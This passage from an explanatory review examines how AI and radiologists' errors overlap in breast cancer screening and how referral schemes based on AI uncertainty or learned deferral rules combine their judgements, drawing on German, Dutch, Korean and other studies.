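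### Which cells a study can fill

Most studies start from a group of women or cancers that leaves out part of the joint error table.

| Cancers in the study | Both right | Only the AI right | Only the human right | Neither right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Those that radiologists found at screening | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Interval cancers | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Those that the AI missed | No | No | Yes | Yes |
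| Those on which the AI and the human disagreed | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Those that either the AI or radiologists found, without follow-up | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| All cancers, including those found after screening | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Data limited to screen-detected cancers show none of the shared misses. A cancer that no reader acted on is recorded as a healthy exam, so an AI is scored as correct if it also clears the exam and as raising a false alarm if it flags it.

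Letting the AI send women for further tests fixes half of this problem. In the study by Lehnen and colleagues, two radiologists and the AI system Transpara each read the mammograms of 15,356 women at six German sites. Every exam that any of the three flagged went to a consensus meeting. This led to 115 cancer diagnoses. The radiologists and the AI had both flagged 92 of these cancers, the AI alone 10, and the radiologists alone 13.

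The three readers together have a sensitivity of 100% in these data because the study could not count cancers that all three missed. That count is therefore zero, which makes the errors appear negatively correlated (phi = −0.11). If the errors were unrelated, the usual estimate of the number of cancers missed by all three would be 10 × 13 / 92, or between one and two. But the evidence on shared difficulty suggests that the errors are related.

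The German screening programme, which found about 70% to 72% of cancers between 2011 and 2016, gives a rough upper figure for shared misses. If the two radiologists did no better than that, their 105 cancers came from a total of about 148. The AI would have caught 10 of the 43 they missed, leaving 33 that both missed and a phi of about 0.6. The figure of 33 is probably too high, because some interval cancers start after the screen, but the same published counts are compatible with two shared misses or with thirty. The count for the AI alone may also be too low, since a consensus meeting can reject a correct flag, as one did in the London second-reader study.

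Counting the cancers that both the AI and the radiologist miss requires following up the women whom both cleared. *Mammography Study Shows Elevated Future Breast Cancer Risk* (Hall, 2025) describes a Korean study that followed 82,899 women for a median of 5.3 years. Women whom only the AI had flagged were 2.3 times as likely to develop breast cancer as those whom both had cleared, while women whom only the radiologist had flagged were just 15% more likely. Five years of follow-up finds slow-growing cancers that one year would miss, but it is probably too long for counting missed cancers because it also includes many that did not exist at the time of the mammogram.

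The human also needs to read without seeing the AI's answer. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, an AI acted as first reader, and the human second readers could see its marks. The second readers missed 45 cancers. The AI had also missed 32 of these, and it had marked the other 13, which the second readers dismissed. The second readers may have missed some of the 32 because the AI had not marked them.

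### Flagged, located and visible

To look for shared misses among interval cancers, researchers run the AI on the mammograms that the radiologists passed and count how many it flags. A simple count overstates how many of these cancers the AI would help catch. The AI may have flagged an exam because of a harmless spot elsewhere in the breast, and even a mark in the right place may point to something that no radiologist would act on.

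Moshina, Larsen and colleagues (2026) counted all three in *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, a study of 46 interval cancers from Bergen, Norway. Tomosynthesis is a form of mammography that shows the breast in thin slices. Three radiologists who knew where each cancer was later found reviewed the earlier images, and the researchers compared the location of the AI's strongest mark with that of the tumour.

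| What counts as a find by the AI | Found | Missed by both |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A score of 8 or more out of 10 | 27 (59%) | 19 (41%) |
| The same, with the strongest mark on the cancer | 16 (35%) | 30 (65%) |
| The same, with signs that might have led to recall | 10 (22%) | 36 (78%) |

The number of shared misses nearly doubles from the first row to the last, although the cancers and the AI stay the same. Even the last row may be optimistic, because the radiologists described the signs as obvious in only 5 of the 10 cases. In the other 5, the signs were subtle and would not necessarily have justified a recall.

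The American study of 148 interval cancers found a similar gap between flagging a mammogram and locating the cancer in it. Its AI could score 131 of the mammograms. It flagged 90% of those with a clear reading error, 89% of those with faint signs that a radiologist could have acted on, and 72% of those whose signs were too faint to act on. But depending on the type of interval cancer, it located only 35% to 68% of the cancers that had been visible at screening, and between none and half of those that had not been visible.

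Another way to discount flags raised by chance is to compare how often the AI flags cancers with how often it flags healthy women. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025) studied 119 interval cancers from eastern Switzerland. Three radiologists read the old mammograms, mixed in with 90 normal exams, without knowing where the cancers were. A panel then judged that 37 of the cancers had been potentially missed and that the other 82 had shown nothing to act on. At a score threshold of 50 out of 100, the AI flagged 51.4% of the potentially missed cancers, 13.4% of the other 82, and 13.4% of a reference group of women without cancer. At that threshold, the AI was therefore no more likely to flag the cancers that radiologists could not see even on a second look than to flag a healthy woman. The reference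 group came from the manufacturer and not from the Swiss programme, so the exact match is partly luck.

More than half of the 30 Swiss interval cancers that scored 50 or more came from screening exams that had already gone to a consensus meeting. Radiologists had noticed something in these exams but concluded, in some cases after more tests, that it was harmless, so the women received a negative result. An extra flag from the AI would have sent the exams to a consensus meeting, which they had already had.

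An AI system can also flag a mammogram because it shows signs of risk rather than a tumour. According to UCLA Health's *AI may help identify breast cancers missed by mammograms*, some systems may pick up patterns linked to a higher risk of cancer before the cancer becomes visible. That could help decide whom to screen more often, but recalling the woman immediately would probably find no tumour.

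Cancers look easier to detect in hindsight. The Norwegian reviewers, who knew the location, judged that 39% of the interval cancers had been obvious or had shown subtle but significant signs. The Swiss reviewers, who initially did not know the location, judged that 31% had potentially been missed. The screening methods and categories also differed, so hindsight explains at most part of the gap. Neither figure measures how often a radiologist with a minute per exam would have recalled these women.

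### Cancers that the AI misses

To measure the overlap, a Korean study started instead with the cancers the AI missed. It ran a commercial AI, Lunit Insight MMG, on mammograms from 1,082 women with 1,097 invasive cancers. The Radiological Society of North America's article *How Well Does AI Detect Invasive Breast Cancers?* explains that the researchers counted a cancer as missed unless the AI marked the right place. By that strict standard, the AI missed 154 cancers, or 14%. Radiologists looking back judged 61.7% of these, about 95, to be actionable, meaning they could see enough to justify further tests.

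Radiologists may not have found a cancer at the time even if it was judged actionable in hindsight. The RSNA article also reports that radiologists had missed about a third of the cancers the AI missed, or roughly 50. They had therefore found about two-thirds, which is close to the 61.7% judged actionable, so the hindsight figure doesn't seem to overstate the radiologists' performance much in this sample.

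The roughly 50 shared misses are less than 5% of the 1,097 cancers, far below the shares in the interval-cancer studies, but this sample was much easier. Hall (2025) notes in *New Study Examines Key Factors with False Negatives on AI Mammography Analysis* that more than 40% of the cancers were in the highest category of suspicion. If the errors were unrelated, radiologists would have had to miss a third of all the cancers to produce this many shared misses, which is hard to believe when so many were obvious. The overlap is therefore probably well above chance here too.

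### Do the two miss different kinds of cancer?

If the AI and the radiologists had trouble with different kinds of cancer, a service could look for cases where one is likely to catch what the other misses. The evidence on whether they do is limited and partly contradictory.

van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers*, collected 26 cancers on which Lunit's AI and human readers had disagreed. The AI had missed 15 of them and a human reader had missed 11. Fourteen radiologists then described each cancer without knowing who had missed it. The next table sets their findings beside those from the Korean and German studies. Luminal cancers respond to hormones and often grow slowly, while triple-negative ones tend to be aggressive.

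| | Korean cancers (Hall) | German screening (Lehnen): found by the AI and by the average radiologist | Disagreements (van Winkel): missed by the AI and by humans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Size | 2 cm or less: 82% of those the AI missed, 61% of those it found | Up to 1 cm: 36 and 28 of 39 | Median 9 mm and 21 mm |
| Dense breasts | 59% of the AI's actionable misses | Not reported | 5 of 15 and 8 of 11 |
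| Appearance | 23% of the AI's actionable misses lay outside the usual areas of the breast | Distorted tissue: 33 and 24 of 36 | Calcium specks: 18% and 27% of descriptions |
| Tumour type | AI missed 17% of luminal and 15% of triple-negative cancers | Slow-growing luminal: 53 and 40 of 59; triple-negative: 8 and 10 of 12 | Not reported |

The studies conflict most clearly on cancer size. Lunit's AI tended to miss small cancers in both studies that used it, and in the direct comparison the cancers that humans missed were more than twice as large as those the AI missed. In Germany, Transpara found more of the small cancers than the average radiologist did. The two products may have different weaknesses, but results also vary for the same product. Lehnen and colleagues found Transpara strong on distorted tissue, which often appears as lines radiating from a point. But *Frequency and characteristics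 of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, a systematic review, cites a Swedish study in which Transpara gave low scores to seven cancers, six of which were masses with these radiating lines in dense breasts.

The results on tumour type are easier to reconcile. Lunit's AI missed luminal cancers more often than other types, while all nine invasive cancers that only Transpara found in Germany were slow-growing luminal ones. Both can be true if these cancers are hard for software and even harder for people. That would count as shared difficulty in the covariance, even though the AI does better on them. Finding more of them also has a drawback, since some slow-growing cancers might never have caused harm.

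The four triple-negative cancers that Transpara missed are more worrying, because radiologists had caught all four and three had scores well below the threshold. A rule that clears low-scoring exams would have missed those three. Four cancers are too few to establish a pattern, and Lehnen and colleagues point out that the MASAI trial found a larger number of aggressive cancers with the AI than without it.

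Density is a weak guide as well. More than 70% of the women in the Korean sample had dense breasts, so the 59% of actionable misses that were in dense breasts is not disproportionate. In the 26 disagreements, dense breasts were more common among the cancers that humans missed. This suggests an AI may be less affected by density than people are, but 10 of those 11 cancers came from one hospital in Padua. The 14 radiologists also agreed poorly on what they saw.

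None of these comparisons describes the cancers that both the AI and the human readers miss. A study of disagreements excludes them by design, and the German study could not identify them. A feature that is rare among disagreements may be rare among cancers generally, or common among those that both miss.

### How large the overlap is

If the AI's errors were unrelated to the radiologists' errors, its miss rate would be the same for cancers the radiologists found and cancers they did not find. The table gives both rates for four sets of data. In the last set, from Massachusetts General Hospital, an AI located 84.4% of the cancers that radiologists had found on tomosynthesis (The ASCO Post, *AI Enhances Detection of Missed Breast Cancers on Screening Tomosynthesis*) and nearly one-third of the interval cancers (HealthDay, *AI Correctly Localized Almost One Third of Interval Cancers*, 2025).

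| | AI missed, among cancers humans found | AI missed, among cancers humans missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| San Francisco screening | 20% | 55% |
| Korean breast cancer survivors | 16% | 69% |
| UK test set (Alberdi and colleagues) | 14% | 58% |
| Massachusetts General Hospital | 16% | More than two-thirds |

The four AI programs gave strikingly similar results, although one is more than twenty years old and the groups of women were very different. Each program missed between a seventh and a fifth of the cancers that humans found, and more than half of those that humans missed, a rate roughly three to four times as high. Some of the cancers that humans missed were not there to be found, which inflates the difference, but these data do not support the assumption that AI and human errors are unrelated.

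Multiplying the share of all cancers that screening misses by the AI's miss rate on interval cancers gives an estimate of how many cancers both miss. An interval-cancer study can't give this estimate alone because it leaves out the cancers that screening found. Double reading in the MASAI control group missed about 26 of every 100 cancers. Applying the Norwegian miss rates to those 26 gives about 11 shared misses if any AI flag counts as finding the cancer, 17 if the AI must mark the right place, and 20 if the signs must also be visible to a radiologist. If an AI missed 16 of every 100 cancers independently of the radiologists, both would miss only about 4.

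The ceiling for an AI combined with double reading would then lie between 80% and 89%, compared with 74% for double reading alone. This estimate is rough because it combines a Norwegian study of 46 cancers on tomosynthesis with Swedish results from ordinary mammograms. The largest possible gain is 6 to 15 cancers in 100, depending mostly on what counts as a find. The lower end is safer for planning, because a flag in the wrong place rarely leads anyone to the cancer. RSNA's *AI Catches One-Third of Interval Breast Cancers Missed at Screening* (2025), a press release on the Massachusetts study, describes reducing interval cancers "by up to one-third". A reduction of one-third would require radiologists to act on every correct mark, even where they see nothing themselves.

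## Referring the cases on which the AI is unsure

The simplest referral rule sends humans the exams with mid-range AI scores. Two large simulations on past mammograms, one German and one Dutch, have tested it.

### Setting the two thresholds

Leibig and colleagues ran the German simulation with an AI from Vara, a company in Berlin. Their 1.19 million exams came from eight screening sites. They used exams from six sites to train the AI, set its thresholds and run a first test, with different women in each set. The other two sites supplied an external test set of 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal exams.

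The procedure for setting the thresholds has five steps:

1. Run the AI on validation data, a set of exams with known outcomes that played no part in training.
2. Place the lower threshold so that a chosen share of the cancers, such as 97%, scores above it. With 1,000 cancers, the 30 lowest-scoring ones fall below the threshold, and the AI will wrongly clear them.
3. Place the upper threshold so that a chosen share of the normal exams, such as 98%, scores below it. With 20,000 healthy women, the AI will wrongly flag the 400 who score highest.
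4. Combine the AI's decisions outside the two thresholds with the radiologists' recorded decisions between them, and calculate the sensitivity and specificity of the whole.
5. Repeat this for other pairs of thresholds, pick one pair, and test it unchanged on new exams.

Sarah Verboom, who led the Dutch simulation, explains in an AJMC interview, *Uncertainty Metrics in AI-Assisted Mammograms Screenings* (2025), that an AI that clears exams needs a threshold with very high sensitivity. The threshold for a safety net can have lower sensitivity, but it needs very high specificity, since flagging even 2% of healthy women means about 200 false alarms per 10,000 exams.

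Leibig's team looked for the pair of thresholds that raised the radiologists' sensitivity the most without lowering their specificity. On the validation data, the best pair was 97% for the lower threshold and 98% for the upper one.

The test on new exams matters because a threshold's sensitivity can change on new data. For the AI working alone, the team chose a single threshold that gave 86% sensitivity on the validation data. The same threshold gave 84.2% for new women from the same six sites and 84.6% at the two external sites. Tuning a threshold on the test data hides such drops. Sossavi and colleagues note that a Turkish simulation in their review, by Seker and colleagues, tuned its threshold this way. The simulated referral scheme found 5.43 cancers per 1,000 women against 3.69 for double reading, with fewer recalls, but some of that gain may come from the tuning.

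### What each threshold contributes

On the external test set, the German referral scheme was better than both the AI and the average single radiologist:

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| Average single radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| Referral scheme | 89.8% | 94.3% |

The AI cleared 63.0% of the normal exams without a human decision. No other single threshold would have let the AI alone match the scheme. A lower threshold would raise its sensitivity but reduce its specificity below 91.3%, and a higher one would raise its specificity but reduce its sensitivity.

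The gains look small as percentages. Fisches et al., in *Strategies for integrating artificial intelligence into mammography screening programmes*, put the German programme's detection rate at about 63 cancers per 10,000 exams. At that rate, for every 10,000 women screened, the scheme flags between one and two more cancers than a single radiologist does, and about 100 fewer healthy women.

Leibig's team tried 16 pairs of thresholds. The next table shows each pair's sensitivity, then specificity, on the external data. Rows show the share of validation cancers above the lower threshold, and columns show the share of normal validation exams below the upper one.

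| Lower threshold | Normal exams cleared | Upper: 99% | Upper: 98% | Upper: 97% | Upper: 95% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 73.8% | 86.8 / 95.9 | 88.3 / 95.2 | 89.0 / 94.5 | 90.6 / 92.9 |
| 97% | 63.0% | 88.4 / 95.0 | 89.8 / 94.3 | 90.6 / 93.7 | 92.1 / 92.1 |
| 98% | 53.1% | 89.3 / 94.4 | 90.7 / 93.7 | 91.5 / 93.0 | 93.0 / 91.4 |
| 99% | 44.5% | 89.6 / 94.0 | 91.0 / 93.3 | 91.8 / 92.6 | 93.3 / 91.0 |

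The rows differ only in the amount of triage, and the columns differ only in the safety net. From the top row to the bottom, sensitivity rises by about 2.8 points because the AI clears fewer cancers that a radiologist would have found. Specificity falls by 1.9 points because the AI spares fewer healthy women a false alarm. From the left column to the right, sensitivity rises by about 3.7 points and specificity falls by about 3.

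The table has no entry for triage alone or for the safety net alone, but the differences between its entries put limits on the effect of each. The team chose thresholds of 97% and 98%. Moving the lower threshold from 97% to 99% recovers 1.2 points of sensitivity, so triage at 97% must lower sensitivity by at least that much. The loss is probably no more than about 2.2 points, since the AI should clear only about 1% of the cancers at the 99% threshold. The full scheme's sensitivity is still 2.6 points higher than the radiologist's, so the safety net must add roughly 4 to 5 points. By the same reasoning, triage raises specificity by about 2 points and the safety net lowers it by about 1.

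So triage alone would have lowered sensitivity, and the safety net alone would have lowered specificity. Together, each more than makes up for the loss the other causes. Eight of the 16 pairs beat the single radiologist on both measures, but seven lost some specificity, and the pair with the most triage and the weakest safety net lost a little sensitivity.

As the safety net widens, it also flags more healthy women for each extra cancer it catches. Moving the upper threshold from 99% to 98% flags about 75 more healthy women per extra cancer, and moving it from 97% to 95% flags nearly 170. Fan's team counted one lost cancer as equal to 162 false alarms, and by that ratio the harm and benefit of the last step are about equal. The harm is smaller in Germany, where a flag leads first to a consensus meeting, which can still clear the woman.

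### How a weaker AI can improve the result

The AI in this simulation was worse than the average radiologist on both measures, yet adding it improved both. The scheme can differ from the radiologist only on the exams the AI decides, and from the AI only on those it refers, so the published figures show how the two compare in each part of the caseload, in points of overall sensitivity or specificity:

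| AI minus radiologist | On exams the AI decides | On referred exams | On all exams |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitivity | +2.6 | −5.2 | −2.6 |
| Specificity | +1.0 | −3.0 | −2.0 |

Out of every 100 cancers, the AI finds 2.6 more than the radiologist among exams with extreme scores and 5.2 fewer among exams with middle scores. The scheme benefits from both differences because it lets the AI decide the exams with extreme scores and refers the others to the radiologist.

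Leibig and colleagues support referral with the AI's AUC, which was 0.951 on all external exams and 0.982 on those it was confident about. On its own, that rise proves little, because dropping the middle scores raises the AUC of almost any test. Suppose four healthy women score 1, 2, 3 and 6, and four women with cancer score 4, 7, 8 and 9. The AUC is 0.94, since one of the 16 pairs is in the wrong order. Without the women who score 4 and 6, the AUC is 1, although the test is the same. The more useful evidence is that the radiologists did worse than the AI on the exams it was confident about.

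The gain in sensitivity varied by type of cancer. On the external data, it was 4.9 points for in-situ cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue, and 2.5 points for invasive ones. It was 4.4 points for calcifications and 1.9 for masses. No subgroup had a significant loss, whereas the AI alone did worse than the radiologist in several. Finding an extra invasive cancer probably benefits a woman more than finding an extra in-situ one, so the average gain of 2.6 points may slightly overstate the scheme's benefit.

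### Measuring uncertainty with entropy

Verboom's team at Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands gave their AI two outputs, a score for how suspicious an exam looks and a measure of its own uncertainty. Verboom's reason for adding the second was that neural networks tend to be overconfident, so the probability they assign to cancer can be a poor guide to how reliable that judgement is. RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes the team's simulation, which covered 41,469 exams of 15,522 women in Utrecht and included 366 cancers, 34 of them interval cancers.

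The AI marks suspicious regions in the breast, estimates the probability that each is malignant, and then combines these estimates into a score for the exam. If the uncertainty is above a set limit, two radiologists read the exam as usual, whatever the score. Otherwise, the score alone determines whether the woman is recalled.

The team compared eight measures of uncertainty. Some of them require running the network several times on the same region, with random parts of it switched off each time, so that the answers vary. An earlier paper by the same group explains two ways to use those answers. Verboom, Kroes and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating deep learning model uncertainty of breast lesion classification*, compared their variance with the entropy of their average. For an average probability *p*, the entropy is

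*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

*H* is 0 when *p* is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum of 1 when *p* is 0.5. For *p* = 0.1, the two terms are 0.33 and 0.14, so *H* is 0.47. The table below shows both measures for four invented regions, each with three runs.

| Probability of cancer in three runs | Average | Entropy | Variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5%, 10%, 15% | 10% | 0.47 | 0.002 |
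| 40%, 40%, 40% | 40% | 0.97 | 0 |
| 10%, 40%, 70% | 40% | 0.97 | 0.06 |
| 85%, 90%, 95% | 90% | 0.47 | 0.002 |

Variance measures disagreement between runs, so the second region counts as perfectly certain and the third as very uncertain. Entropy is the same for both because their averages are equally close to 50%.

The choice between variance and entropy hardly mattered in the 2024 study, which tested both on 6,477 regions. At the same specificity as double reading, the network recognised 92.1% of the malignant regions overall. In the more certain half of the regions, it recognised 96.9% with variance and 97.1% with entropy. In the larger simulation, entropy computed only for the most suspicious region was the best of the eight measures. Verboom told AJMC that the team had expected a measure covering all the suspicious regions to do better.

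The winning measure, entropy, depends only on the average probability and is the same for 10% as for 90%. A limit on entropy is therefore equivalent to two thresholds on a plain score, set at equal distances from 50% and applied to the most suspicious region. The Dutch rule is close to the German one, except that the German team could move each threshold separately.

The AI's probabilities can't be taken literally either. In the published examples, an exam with an uncertainty of 0.57 was classed as certain and one with 0.86 as uncertain. If the team used the formula above, an entropy of 0.57 corresponds to a probability of about 13% (or 87%), and 0.86 to about 28% (or 72%). Every uncertain exam must then have had a region to which the AI gave at least a 13% chance of cancer. But 61.9% of all exams were uncertain, and fewer than 1% of those showed cancer. With realistic probabilities, nearly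 every exam would have an entropy close to zero and be classed as certain. The entropy is useful for ranking exams, but the limit above which an exam counts as uncertain has to be set from data.

### Equal accuracy with less reading

Verboom's team used half of the women to find the limits that sent the fewest exams to radiologists while keeping detection at least as high, and recalls at least as low, as under double reading. On the other half, the results were:

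| | Double reading | Referral scheme |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exams that radiologists read | 100% | 61.9% |
| Women recalled per 1,000 exams | 23.9 | 23.6 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 exams | 6.7 | 6.6 |

The AI's AUC was 0.96 on the exams it was certain about and 0.87 on the others. On the certain exams, at the same specificity, it found 85.4% of the cancers and double reading found 88.9%, a gap that could be due to chance. The scheme could beat double reading only if the AI did better than two radiologists on those exams, and there is no sign that it did. The scheme was clearly better than the AI alone, which had to recall 52.8 women per 1,000 to find about as many cancers. It therefore matched the accuracy of double reading with 38% fewer exams to read, but did not show complementarity. The team had aimed for this, choosing the limits to save reading rather than to find more cancers.

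AJMC's *AI Assisted Mammogram Readings Reduce Radiologist Workload, Maintain Performance* reports that the AI found 62.1% of the cancers, compared with 69.2% for a single radiologist at the same specificity. The researchers expect a better model to save radiologists more reading or raise accuracy.

Referral saved work here partly because the AI could recall women as well as clear them. When it could only clear exams, radiologists had to read 91.1% of them to keep detection and recalls about the same, since rule-out triage can't find extra cancers to offset the ones it misses. The difference between 61.9% and 91.1% isn't evidence that entropy is a better signal than the score, because the two schemes also differ in what the AI may decide.

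Verboom told Allegretto, in *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*, that radiologists also made more mistakes on the exams where the AI was uncertain. The published rates suggest how many more. About 9.8 per 1,000 certain exams and 8.6 per 1,000 uncertain ones showed cancer, and double reading found 72.3% of all the cancers. If it found 88.9% of those in the certain group, it found only a little over 60% of those in the uncertain group. Referring uncertain exams to radiologists still makes sense because the AI did even worse on them. Some schemes instead use past human decisions to learn which cases people judge better.

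The AI was confidently wrong about only one cancer that radiologists had found, so the scheme would have missed it. It was an in-situ cancer, visible as calcium specks, in a 52-year-old woman. The first radiologist had missed it and the second had caught it. The AI alone would also have missed two invasive cancers that both radiologists had flagged, but it was uncertain about them, so the scheme would have sent them to radiologists.

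At the specificity of double reading, the AI missed about one in seven of the cancers among the exams classed as certain. An editorial by the radiologist Pascal Baltzer, which Allegretto quotes, is therefore generous in calling the AI's output on these exams "consistently accurate". The estimates are also imprecise, because the test half contained fewer than 200 cancers. The ASCO Post's *Hybrid AI Approach With Uncertainty Quantification for Mammography Reading* gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.5 to 7.7 per 1,000 for the scheme's detection rate. The comparison with double reading is somewhat more precise than this interval suggests, because the two methods give identical answers on every referred exam.

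About 19% of the recalls would have come from the AI with no radiologist involved. Most women want at least one radiologist to look at their mammogram, and Verboom suggests having radiologists review these recalls too. This would add little work, because the AI's recalls amount to about 4.5 exams per 1,000, so the share of exams that radiologists read would rise from 61.9% to about 62.4%. However, radiologists could dismiss some of the cancers that the AI had correctly recalled.

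### What simulations on past records assume

Both simulations assume that radiologists would make the same decisions under the new scheme as they did when reading the full caseload. In the workflow that Leibig and colleagues propose, radiologists would read every exam the AI does not clear, including those that may later trigger a warning. These make up about 37% of the exams but contain about 97% of the cancers, so cancer would be about 2.6 times as common among the exams they read as before. This may make readers more alert, or lead them to flag more healthy women.

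In the Dutch scheme the AI also removes the most suspicious exams, so the cancer rate among the referred exams is almost unchanged. But the referred exams come more often from younger women with dense breasts and may take longer to read. If they do, reading 38% fewer exams would save less than 38% of the time.

The simulation also assumes that radiologists accept the AI's confident decisions, right or wrong. Leibig's team plans to present these decisions as a pre-filled normal report for exams the AI clears, and as a warning when a radiologist passes an exam it rates highly suspicious. The team points out that correcting the AI's mistakes could only improve the results. But rejecting its correct warnings would make the results worse, and this is a real risk because each warning contradicts a decision the radiologist has just made. If the safety net adds 4 to 5 points of sensitivity and triage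 removes 1 to 2, the gain disappears once radiologists accept only a third to a half of the correct warnings.

The two simulations also use different standards of comparison. The German scheme's 89.8% is higher than the average single radiologist's result but lower than that of double reading, which is 100% on these data by construction. In the German proposal, a second reader would still see the exams. But if both readers used the same AI in the same way, no human would read the exams it cleared, and the programme would miss about 3% of the cancers it now finds.

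In a Danish simulation, Lauritzen and colleagues compared double reading with a referral scheme in which the AI cleared exams that scored below 5 out of 10 and recalled women who scored above 9.989. According to figures that Sossavi and colleagues extracted, the scheme detected 12 fewer cancers than double reading but spared 529 healthy women a recall.

A later study from Vara's researchers gives referral its best result against double reading. Fisches et al. simulated seven ways of adding a newer version of the AI to screening programmes. On 1.66 million German exams, the results for whole programmes were:

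| | Cancers found per 1,000 | Women recalled | Reading saved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Double reading | 6.32 | 4.11% | None |
| AI alone | 6.37 | 3.80% | All |
| AI replaces one reader | 6.49 | 4.01% | 49% |
| Referral scheme for the whole programme | 6.85 | 3.55% | 84% |

Here the scheme beats both double reading and an AI that is about as good as double reading, so this would be complementarity by the stricter standard. The evidence from Britain is weaker. The same kind of scheme found 8.59 cancers per 1,000 there, against 8.19 for the programme, but the confidence interval of 8.12 to 9.06 includes the programme's rate, so there may have been no gain.

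A simulated scheme can find more cancers than the screening programme did only if it is credited with some that the programme missed, which may overstate its gains. *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms*, a Norwegian simulation, estimated that having the AI clear the lower-scoring exams would detect 6.0 cancers per 1,000, just under the 6.1 for double reading. That estimate could rise to 6.3, slightly above double reading, if consensus meetings had recalled the women they discussed who later had interval cancers.

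Leibig's team avoided this problem by excluding interval cancers. The results therefore count neither the interval cancers the AI would have flagged nor those it would have missed along with the radiologists, and 89.8% is well above the share of all cancers the scheme would find. The team also excluded women without a normal follow-up within four and a half years, including some who were attending their last screening at 69. Sossavi and colleagues rated the study at high risk of bias in patient selection.

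Vara paid for the German study, employed several of its researchers, and helped analyse the data and write the paper. The evaluation code and the data behind the figures are public, but the AI's code is not. The Dutch study had public and charity funding and found no gain over human readers. We can infer little about bias from that difference, because the Dutch study used double reading as its standard and had a weaker AI. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* provides stronger evidence from live use in the German programme, where radiologists could ignore the warnings.

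## Referring the cases that humans judge better

When an AI is unsure about a case, it may well be wrong, but a human may do no better. The example below groups 1,000 cases into three bands by how sure the AI is.

| | Cases | AI accuracy | Human accuracy | AI right | Human right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Band 1 (AI least sure) | 100 | 60% | 60% | 60 | 60 |
| Band 2 | 100 | 75% | 90% | 75 | 90 |
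| Band 3 (AI most sure) | 800 | 98% | 95% | 784 | 760 |
| All | 1,000 | 91.9% | 91.0% | 919 | 910 |

A rule based on the AI's uncertainty, such as two thresholds on its score, refers band 1 first. The human gets 60 of those 100 cases right, the same number as the AI, so the extra reading leaves the total at 919. Referring band 2 instead raises the total to 934, more than either the AI or the human gets alone. Referring both bands also gives 934, but the human has to read twice as many cases. If the human were only 50% accurate in band 1, referring that band would lower the total to 909.

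A referral rule should therefore be based on the expected human advantage, which is the human's probability of getting a case right minus the AI's. This is zero in band 1, +15 percentage points in band 2 and −3 in band 3. The advantage is "expected" because the rule must assign a case before the human reads it. In screening, where a missed cancer does more harm than a false alarm, the rule must compare expected harm instead of error rates.

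The AI's uncertainty is a good proxy for this advantage if human accuracy falls less than the AI's as cases get harder. That seems to have happened in the Dutch simulation, where radiologists also made more mistakes on the uncertain exams but the AI's accuracy fell further. The same pattern may not hold elsewhere. Sometimes the advantage depends on the type of disease. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* reports that radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis from liver scans, while the AI was better at diagnosing early fibrosis (scarring).

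### Learning to defer

*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) introduced "learning to defer", which trains a referral rule on human decisions as well as on the right answers. The paper gives the example of a skin cancer AI that is poor at recognising melanomas without pigment. If doctors are even worse at recognising them, the AI should decide these cases despite its uncertainty. The AI should refer more cases than it would based on uncertainty alone when the doctor knows the illness well.

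Let *s* be 1 for a case that the rule refers and 0 for a case that the AI decides. Training minimises the sum, over all cases, of

(1 − *s*) × (the AI's loss on the case) + *s* × (the human's loss on the case)

Here "loss" is a penalty for a wrong or badly hedged answer. Chow's rule for rejecting printed characters has the same first term but replaces the human's loss with a fixed penalty. Madras and colleagues prove that the two methods coincide if the human's loss is the same on every case. Referring by the AI's doubt is therefore a special case of learning to defer, and it is the right method when humans judge every case equally well.

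The team trained the rule in two ways. The simpler method keeps an existing AI and searches for the two score thresholds that minimise the total loss. The second method trains the AI and the rule together, and bases the rule on the details of the case as well as the AI's output. Only the second method can learn that humans are unreliable on one type of case and reliable on another when the AI gives both types the same score.

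Real human decisions were hard to obtain, so Madras and colleagues simulated the human with a second neural network. In one test, the AI and a simulated judge predicted which criminal defendants would reoffend on bail. The judge knew whether each defendant had gone on to reoffend violently, but the team reversed 30% of its decisions on defendants who were younger than average. This made the judge less accurate overall than the AI, yet the best combination of the two outperformed both. The learned rule referred more older defendants and fewer younger ones to the judge than a rule based on the AI's uncertainty did. The test favors the method, because the judge was given information about violent reoffending, which is part of the outcome to be predicted.

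Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, estimated the two error rates separately. They studied diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that doctors grade from photographs of the retina. They left the diagnostic AI unchanged and trained two small networks, one to predict whether doctors would misgrade a photograph and one to predict whether the AI would. Each photograph's triage score is the predicted human error minus the predicted AI error, and the AI takes the photographs with the highest scores. In the three-band example, the score is +3 points for band 3, zero for band 1 and −15 for band 2, so the AI would take band 2 last.

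Doctors alone had an error rate of about 5.5%, the AI alone about 4%, and the combination about 3.5%. Part of the gain comes from sending each photograph to the better judge, and part comes from reusing the time that doctors save. If the AI decides 60% of the photographs, doctors can read each of the rest two and a half times on average without exceeding one reading per photograph overall. Referring photographs based only on the AI's uncertainty also beat both the doctors and the AI, but by less.

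Raghu and colleagues also ranked the photographs by the true error rates, which no real scheme could know in advance. This worked much better than ranking by predicted error rates, so the weak point is predicting who will err. One reason may be that the network for human error learned from disagreement among doctors who graded the same photograph. When all the doctors make the same mistake, they agree, and the network learns that the photograph is easy.

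### Training the AI and the rule together

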